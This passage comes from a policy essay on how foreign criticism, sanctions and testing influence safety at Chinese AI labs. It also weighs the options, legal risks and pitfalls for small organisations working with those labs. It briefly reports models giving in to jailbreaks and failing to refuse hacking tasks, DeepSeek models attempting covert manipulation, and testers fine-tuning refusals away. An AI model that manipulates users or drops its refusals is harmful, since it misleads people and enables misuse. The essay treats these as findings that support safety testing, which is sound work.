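In September Anthropic published its findings, including precise figures for how often attackers could get past the safeguards. In October Irregular still found no refusals. Z.ai is not known to have released a repaired version of GLM-5.3 in between. Public criticism may have encouraged the company to be careful before the release, but it did not visibly improve the model afterwards.

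The evidence from Moonshot is weaker still. The reported restrictions came more than four months after the British and American findings, so many other things could have caused them. To establish that the restrictions address the problem, someone would have to give a newer Kimi model the hacking tasks that Kimi K3 attempted and count the refusals.

DeepSeek's models got safer between tests. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was much more likely than the April version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though it was still clearly behind the other models tested. Its attempts at covert manipulation were also easier to spot. In October, AsiaOne reported that V4.1 Flash also had stronger safety controls than earlier versions.

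DeepSeek had made these improvements before Concordia AI and Fangcun published their reports, so the reports cannot have caused them. Earlier criticism might have prompted them. CAISI had been publicising DeepSeek's weaknesses since 2025, and *Nature*'s reviewers had asked the company about safety that year. But DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to improve, because customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions.

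Exposure may have had more effect on what DeepSeek publishes. In 2025 it reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks but did not publish the results. Experts told Digitimes that Chinese companies were discreet about such risks to avoid damaging market confidence. One of them, Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said American companies, by contrast, use published risk reports to help raise money. In 2026 DeepSeek paid for an assessment that it could not veto.

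One likely reason is that DeepSeek could no longer keep its models' safety failures secret, since anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the worst result. If DeepSeek said nothing, readers would see only its critics' figures. By commissioning a test with and without its filters, it could at least show that the hosted service was safer. This is an inference, as the company has not explained its decision.

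The Future of Life Institute's rankings have had little visible effect so far. Its reviewers asked Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to publish how they govern safety. DeepSeek did so within five months, although it had not answered the institute's survey. Z.ai had answered the survey but is still not known to have published a full safety framework. If the rankings were the main reason DeepSeek published, Z.ai would probably have published first.

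Foreign criticism may also work through the Chinese government. Graham Webster suggests in Tech Policy Press that China could face recriminations like those over Covid if a Chinese model contributed to a cyber catastrophe. An official worried about that has a reason to read foreign test reports and call the developer. If foreign criticism influenced a company this way, outsiders would see only a Chinese regulator acting.

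### When pressure drives companies away

Pressure sometimes makes a company less dependent on the people applying it. Megvii applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in August 2019, two months before the US added it to the Entity List. The application lapsed, and in 2021 Megvii applied in Shanghai instead. SenseTime had to postpone its Hong Kong listing when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. It relaunched the sale within weeks, without Americans and with large investments from Chinese state-backed funds. Foreign shareholders who might have asked about Xinjiang had less influence afterwards.

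Companies also stop trying to get off a sanctions list if they think removal is impossible. Graylin heard that Huawei regards its place on the Entity List as permanent and no longer asks to be removed. Alibaba and Tencent, by contrast, are lobbying against American designations that they consider unjustified, and removal from such lists was the most common request he heard in Shanghai. Washington could therefore offer to remove a company that ends specified surveillance contracts and lets an outsider confirm it. Sceptics object that removal gives a Chinese company real technology in exchange for goodwill, which is a good reason to insist on the confirmation.

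Z.ai's case shows that the present system distinguishes poorly between kinds of company behaviour. The United States put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai has since answered foreign safety surveys and delayed a release. The military allegation may be a sufficient reason to restrict Z.ai, but its treatment has not shown the company that safety work improves access to American technology.

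In Europe, Chinese developers have mostly stayed out of voluntary codes while continuing to supply the market. Zhang Ying (张颖) argues on the Chinese business site Huxiu that if they commit themselves to Europe, Beijing may restrict the export of the weights of their best models, but if they hold back, they face higher compliance costs and lose their say in how the EU applies its rules. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, which Chinese export law might forbid a company to grant.

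European buyers may have more influence than the codes, but they also want cheap models. Zhang reports that one company, Lindy, cut its AI running costs by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek's V4. European companies became nervous about American suppliers after the US government briefly restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Buyers with these concerns are poorly placed to threaten to leave Chinese suppliers.

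The Korean privacy case and Hikvision's exit from Xinjiang are the best evidence that outside pressure can change what a Chinese company does. In both cases, a government had identified the specific conduct it objected to. Nobody has yet made a comparable demand about frontier risk, such as requiring a developer to pass a named test before it can sell a model. A large customer could make such a demand without a new law. For example, Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software, and could make the contract conditional on seeing the results of dangerous-capability tests.

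## What can a small organisation or an individual do, and what can go wrong?

Small groups have produced things that other people use, such as translations, test results and draft policies, but a five-person nonprofit can't write conditions into Siemens's contracts. Individuals sometimes have more influence. Eight reviewers got DeepSeek to add safety results to its *Nature* paper through ordinary peer review.

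The main career guide to this work is *China-related AI safety and governance* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. 80,000 Hours recommends the path only to people who are well suited to it, and describes its own investigation as shallow. Its 2021 estimate that about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between China and the West is probably too low now.

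80,000 Hours expects the typical person who does this work to have little impact, but recommends it because others could have a great deal. According to its guide, a large impact depends on four conditions: the person is in the right place at the right time, they have good judgement, advanced AI brings large dangers or benefits, and coordination is possible but would not happen anyway. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 6% of the time.

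### Translating and analysing documents

Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has shown how much one person can do with translation. His newsletter, ChinAI, is free, and readers who can afford it pay to support it. They also vote on what he covers. When they chose CAICT's 2026 tests, Ding went back to the institute's report from the previous November and found he had been wrong to tell readers that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed over time to focus largely on hallucination. He had missed the benchmark's detailed tests of coding models, and he published the correction along with the results.

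No Chinese company is known to have changed a product because of ChinAI. Its translations help foreigners, who can argue about what CAICT tests actually found. Concordia AI publishes a similar English newsletter from Beijing and now also tests models for DeepSeek, which shows that translation can lead to other work.

Translators need good Chinese and need to know how much authority a document has. Software can now translate a TC260 framework in seconds, but a reader who doesn't know that the framework is voluntary, or that *anquan* covers censorship as well as weapons, will still misunderstand it. Full-time jobs are scarce, so 80,000 Hours also suggests contract work. It points out that Chinese speakers can also help bring English-language work to Chinese readers, as advisers did with the Chinese edition of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.

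### Testing models and telling the developer

Anyone who can rent a suitable server can test an open-weight model this way. The tester should record the exact version, run it with and without fine-tuning, and keep the logs so that others can check the result. The work requires programming skills, some knowledge of statistics, and help from an expert in the subject.

Small tests can mislead. Suppose one model refuses 80% of dangerous chemistry requests and another refuses 70%. A tester needs about 300 independent questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. With 30 questions, luck could easily make the second model appear to refuse more often.

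Software security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw first and agree on a date for publishing it. This makes sense for AI models too, partly because the developer may spot an error in the test. But a fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded, so a long delay leaves those users unaware of the problem. A few weeks is probably enough for most findings about weak refusals. If the report contains a working jailbreak for weapons advice, the tester should publish the failure rate and keep the prompts private.

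The OpenClaw case, in which researchers from CAICT and two universities reported a flaw and supplied a patch for it, is the best model for this kind of report. Reporting is more complicated for foreigners because, since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security vulnerabilities to MIIT within two days of learning of them. The rules clearly cover a flaw in an agent's software, but it is less clear whether they cover a jailbreak. A tester should assume that the Chinese government will see a serious report soon after the company does.

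### Joint papers and standards

A joint paper can present a foreign idea in terms that Chinese officials already use. In a 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues argued that safety frameworks fit the first two phases of China's existing emergency system, prevention and monitoring. Zhang, the lead author, belonged to both Tsinghua University and the ERA Fellowship, a research programme in Cambridge, England. The group compared the frameworks to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which help once a fire has started.

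Zhang and colleagues also noted that regulators already set numerical thresholds for chatbots, so their proposal would apply a familiar method to new dangers. Officials have not adopted the proposal yet, but a Chinese civil servant could use the paper without having to defend an American company's policy.

Chinese labs can use foreign benchmarks that they didn't help write. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI used two American biology tests in their framework because the tests were public and useful. A small group that writes a good chemistry test could get it used in the same way, provided it documents the test well and releases at least some sample questions.

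Standards are harder to influence. TC260 publishes many of its drafts for comment, and a foreign expert can send suggestions if they can read the Chinese text and meet the deadline. Large foreign companies have had more direct access. The committee admitted Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM about ten years ago. An individual is more likely to get a seat on the international AI standards committee run by ISO and IEC, where China also has a delegation, and can apply through their own country's standards body. A new standard usually takes several years.

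Expert advice has affected binding Chinese rules. In an interview with the Simon Institute, a small Geneva nonprofit, the law professor Zhang Linghan described how experts shaped amendments to the 2023 generative AI measures. Foreigners are unlikely to be among those experts, but they can write papers with them.

### Meetings, fellowships and jobs

On 2 December 2026, Tsinghua, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore held a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong, Xinhua reported. A small organisation could not run an event of that size, but it could propose a panel or hold a private session for 15 people the next day. It would need a trusted Chinese partner, good interpreters and a question narrow enough to answer in an afternoon. Judging by Track 2 dialogues, a meeting can take a long time to affect a company.

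The most useful suggestion from the forum came from Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that he called for mandatory incident reporting and wanted Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. A small group could draft those definitions, test them on 20 past incidents and give them to both sides.

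Hosting a Chinese researcher abroad is one of the cheaper options, since it can require little more than a stipend and some supervision. This kind of arrangement at the ERA Fellowship led to a published paper with authors at three Chinese universities. Visas can be a problem, because Britain requires security vetting for Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI, and American authorities examine Chinese researchers' backgrounds closely.

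Working inside a Chinese lab offers the most direct influence. In October 2025 China launched a K visa to make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to work in the country. 80,000 Hours lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team among possible employers, but recommends joining only if the leadership already cares about the risks, because employees find it hard to change their leaders' attitudes. Lawyers can apply too, since DeepSeek has advertised compliance jobs with titles such as "AGI Legal Counsel".

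Citizenship matters more at think tanks that advise the Chinese government than at organisations that link the two sides, where a mix of nationalities can help. Almost any job based in China requires strong Chinese. The work can also limit job options at home. Close ties to China can make it harder to get an American security clearance, and Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may lose access to some police and judicial posts.

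CMLKevin and Sun's account of understaffed safety work suggests that a newcomer should choose the team even more carefully than the company. ByteDance's new safety department, which also advertised jobs in San Jose, is a better prospect than a lone safety post in a team judged on benchmark scores.

### Can a foreign researcher run a workshop with a Chinese company?

Suppose a European nonprofit wants to hold a two-day workshop in Beijing with a Chinese AI company on testing models for chemical misuse. Under China's law on overseas NGOs, the nonprofit needs a Chinese partner unless it has a registered office in China. According to China Development Brief's *English Translation of China’s New Law on Overseas NGOs*, the partner has to be a state body, a mass organisation, a public institution or a social organisation, so the company doesn't qualify. The nonprofit therefore needs a university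 or an association as its formal partner, and the company's staff can attend as guests.

The partner must file the plans with the local police at least 15 days before the event, as Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) explains. A filing lasts up to a year, but ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs Filing and Beyond* found that a fair number of foreign groups had continued for longer by filing again. The law also bans foreign nonprofits from funding political or for-profit activities, so the workshop should produce a public test rather than private advice that improves the company's product.

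Much depends on who organises the event and where.

| How the organisers set up the workshop | What the NGO law probably requires |
|---|---|
| A Chinese association hosts a private workshop and the foreign nonprofit sends one speaker | No registration or filing |
| The nonprofit co-sponsors a large conference in Beijing | A filing by a qualified Chinese partner |
| A foreign university and a Chinese university hold it together | No filing, under an exemption for academic exchange |
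| A foreign university and a Chinese company hold it together | Unclear, so the organisers should ask the authorities |
| The nonprofit holds it in Hong Kong or Singapore | Nothing for the event itself, because the law covers activities in mainland China |

The first two rows follow examples in *China's Overseas NGO Law*, a guide from ASAE, an American body for associations. For academic exchange, Hogan Lovells' *Chinese new law on foreign NGOs* says exempt institutions must still obey the law's national-security provisions. The consultancy Dezan Shira adds that the exemption is meant for two organisations of the same type, such as two schools, so a university working directly with a company has a weaker claim to it.

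Foreign technology nonprofits can now register an office in Shanghai more easily, because the authorities in the Lin-gang area can sponsor them, and finding a sponsor is the hardest part of registration. The authorities also offer to repay half of some costs, up to two million yuan for global events. Foreign nonprofits opened 62 new offices in China in 2025, the most in five years, and 15 of them were in Shanghai. For a group that plans to work with Chinese labs for years, Shanghai is a better first choice than Beijing.

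China's counter-espionage law is harder to plan for. Since July 2023, it has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets, and it does not define those interests precisely. A question about how a lab tests for chemical misuse is probably safe. Questions about its chip suppliers, military customers or unreported security breaches could get the employee who answers into serious trouble. The organisers should agree on a written agenda with the Chinese partner and stick to it, even in informal conversations over dinner.

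Chinese data laws matter if the company brings real users' conversations, which may contain sensitive personal information. Morgan Lewis warns that the authorities look closely at foreign NGOs that send such data abroad. The simplest solution is to use invented conversations and leave the real ones on the company's servers. Names on an attendance list are unlikely to cause difficulty.

American participants must also follow American law. Export controls generally don't apply to published research or to talks at conferences open to the public. They can apply to unpublished technical information, and sharing even fairly ordinary American technology with a company on the Entity List may require a licence. An American researcher could therefore present a published paper to Z.ai's engineers but should get legal advice before helping them debug a private test. The researcher should also get advice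 before sharing controlled information with a Chinese visitor in California, because the law can treat that as an export to China.

Researchers with American government grants must also disclose foreign positions and funding, and can lose eligibility for grants if they join what the law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. Accepting a paid title from a Chinese lab can cause more trouble than taking part in a workshop. European researchers have more freedom, but their own countries' export rules apply, and American rules can also cover any American technology they bring.

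### Could safety work make Chinese models more capable?

Some safety help will also make AI more capable. CMLKevin and Sun, for example, offer to help labs fix their training environments, which would make agents more capable as well as more honest. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who joins a Chinese lab to make it safer might mainly speed up the technology and make the race between countries worse.

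Supporters of cooperation reply that Chinese labs can read published alignment research anyway, and that a lab will train its next model whether or not a foreigner helps. This argument is convincing for a public paper, but much less so for six months of hands-on help from an experienced engineer, because few labs can learn the same things by reading.

The risk of helping a developer build more capable models varies a lot with the task. Testing whether a model refuses to help with nerve agents gives the developer almost no useful capability, and advice on what to leave out of the training data may even make the model slightly worse at chemistry. Help with reinforcement learning, however, transfers a great deal of capability. A small group can avoid most of this risk by starting with misuse tests, emergency plans and incident reporting.

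### Could foreign support endanger Chinese colleagues?

The NGO law punishes Chinese partners as well as foreigners, and the partners have to stay and explain a failed project when the foreigners can usually go home. If a Chinese researcher knowingly takes money from a foreign nonprofit that has not registered or filed its activity, the police can confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain the people directly responsible for up to ten days. *China FAQ Overseas NGO Law*, a guide from the American legal nonprofit ICNL, also warns that such arrangements put Chinese people and organisations at risk.

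Foreign support can damage a Chinese partner's reputation even when it is legal. A Chinese scientist who argues for stricter testing is more persuasive if critics can't say that an American foundation pays for the work. This is a good reason to let the Chinese partner decide whether to announce the funding, whose name goes first, and whether to sign a public statement. It doesn't justify hiding money from the authorities, which would make the danger much worse.

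Foreigners face some of the same suspicion. In March 2021, China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, in response to European sanctions over Xinjiang. An analyst who publishes good criticism of Chinese policy may lose the access they needed to write it. Groups that do both advocacy and joint research should consider leaving one to others.

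### Could participation lend credit to censorship or surveillance?

A foreign expert's name on a company's safety report can impress customers who never read it. The company might also use the expert's alignment work for censorship. SenseTime, which 80,000 Hours lists among companies that may have relevant jobs, is under American sanctions over technology for identifying Uyghurs. The 80,000 Hours guide discusses trade restrictions as a possible obstacle to a later career, but the reason for the restrictions should matter more.

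One answer is that refusing all contact would not make Chinese models less censored, while a dangerous model can harm people everywhere. That is a fair argument for working on safeguards against pathogens or cyberattacks, but not for improving a general content filter, because Chinese law requires such a filter mainly to enforce political rules.

A researcher can set conditions before starting work with a company. The contract should let them publish the results, including bad ones, and bar the company from using their name in advertising. They should also ask which categories a new filter will cover. If the company wants the project to cover both chemical weapons and "harm to the national image", they can offer to work only on the chemical weapons category, and leave if the company refuses.

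### How China answered the American calls for a slowdown

Poorly judged advocacy can also make safety look like a Western device for holding China back, as happened in September 2026. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed his slowdown in an essay on 12 September, he said that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but he also called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that the measures he proposed would widen America's lead "significantly" over three to five years.

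Chinese officials therefore read a document that both asked them to cooperate and proposed to weaken them. Asked about it on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if America also restricted China's access to computing power.

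Guo was milder the next day, when he was asked again about the calls to slow down and how China assesses AI's risks. He said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). So the ministry was willing to discuss loss of control, but not to accept an American plan for dealing with it.

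State media's response was harsher and lasted longer. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts' claim that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate shared the aim of containing China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market. It also quoted David Sacks, a former White House official, who called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were seeking rules to protect themselves.

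The most worrying claim in that article for safety researchers came from Liu Dian of Fudan University, who told the paper that stricter safety tests and outside audits would raise barriers that only established companies could afford to clear. Tests and audits are among the things outsiders most want from Chinese labs. If Chinese readers come to see them as part of an American business strategy, an engineer at Moonshot or StepFun will find it harder to argue for them.

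Still, Global Times also published experts who wanted cooperation. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) includes the argument that even the winner of an AI race could not escape its dangers. After the September summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, told Newsweek that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to the news report *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

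These replies only partly support the objection. Amodei had combined a slowdown with chip controls, so they don't show how Beijing would have answered a request only for both countries to slow down. It might well have refused that too. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China and said Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Channing Lee's essay for SCSP gives another reason to doubt that Beijing would have agreed. She argues that the main Chinese debate is between Communist Party control and speed, whereas the American one is between safety and speed. A Chinese official may therefore want both tighter control of AI and faster development.

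The Hong Kong forum in December supports her reading. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said there that "development is paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, and compared AI with civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates. Both men rejected a general slowdown and endorsed specific rules.

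In 2023 the response to a proposed pause had been more mixed. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that some specialists in mainland China and Hong Kong supported an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter did not demand chip controls, but that can't explain all of the difference, because China was also further behind then and the supporters were individual experts without the power to make policy.

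### A chemical-misuse test or a campaign for a pause?

Two hypothetical projects each have three staff and 18 months of funding. In the first, a British and a Chinese university build a shared test of whether AI models help people make chemical weapons. In the second, a nonprofit campaigns publicly for Chinese and Western labs to pause training more powerful models.

The test team writes 300 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, and a separate set of harmless laboratory problems that require similar skills. Chemists in both countries grade the answers. The team tests each open-weight model as released, and again after fine-tuning away its refusals. It sends the results to the developer four weeks before publishing them. It releases sample questions and keeps the rest private so that nobody can train on them.

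The campaigners write an open letter, look for well-known signatories in China and America, and lobby governments before the two countries' next round of talks.

| | Shared chemical-misuse test | Public campaign for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Good, because the models are downloadable and two universities can work together | Good in Western countries, almost none in mainland China |
| Legal risk | Moderate and mostly avoidable | Low at home, high for anyone who campaigns in mainland China |
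| Likely effect on Chinese labs within two years | Small but realistic | Very small, unless governments take up the idea |
| Possible harm | Leaked questions, or false reassurance from a good score | A stronger link between safety and containing China, and trouble for Chinese signatories |

DeepSeek and MiniMax could both use the chemistry test, once finished, without changing their policies. DeepSeek says its model cards will summarise outside test results, and MiniMax has committed to third-party evaluations before it releases M4's weights. Chemical weapons are also among the easier subjects for the two governments.

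The private questions are its main legal problem, because they could count as restricted technology if American chemists write them and the team sends them to a company on the Entity List. The team can avoid this by running the test itself and giving each company only its scores and a general description of the failures. Every question should also rely on published chemistry, and none should require a tester to write down a working recipe.

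A good score could do harm if customers took it as proof that a model was safe. The test doesn't measure the risk of hacking or loss of control, and someone may find a jailbreak the following week. The team should therefore always publish the model's score after fine-tuning alongside its normal score, even if the developer dislikes it.

The campaign has a far larger goal. A pause that both governments agreed to and could each verify would reduce many dangers at once, including some that no chemistry test can measure. A campaigner could reasonably prefer a 1% chance of such a pause to a good chance of improving a few model cards. But in 2026 both President Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the proposals to slow down, and a small foreign nonprofit has no obvious way to change the Chinese government's position. If it ran the campaign on the mainland, the police could treat it as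 illegal political activity and detain those responsible for up to 15 days.

For someone who wants to change what Chinese labs do, the test is clearly the better project. The campaign makes more sense for someone who mainly wants to influence their own government, because they can vote, lobby and protest legally at home. Even then, they should demand the same restraint from both countries, keep the proposal separate from chip controls, and not press Chinese scientists to sign. Mandatory incident reporting would be a good first demand, because Gong, a prominent Chinese expert, has already proposed it.

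The test team should decide in advance when to give up. If no Chinese developer has reported its results or changed a model by the end of the 18 months, the team should publish the questions it can safely release and spend any remaining money on something else.
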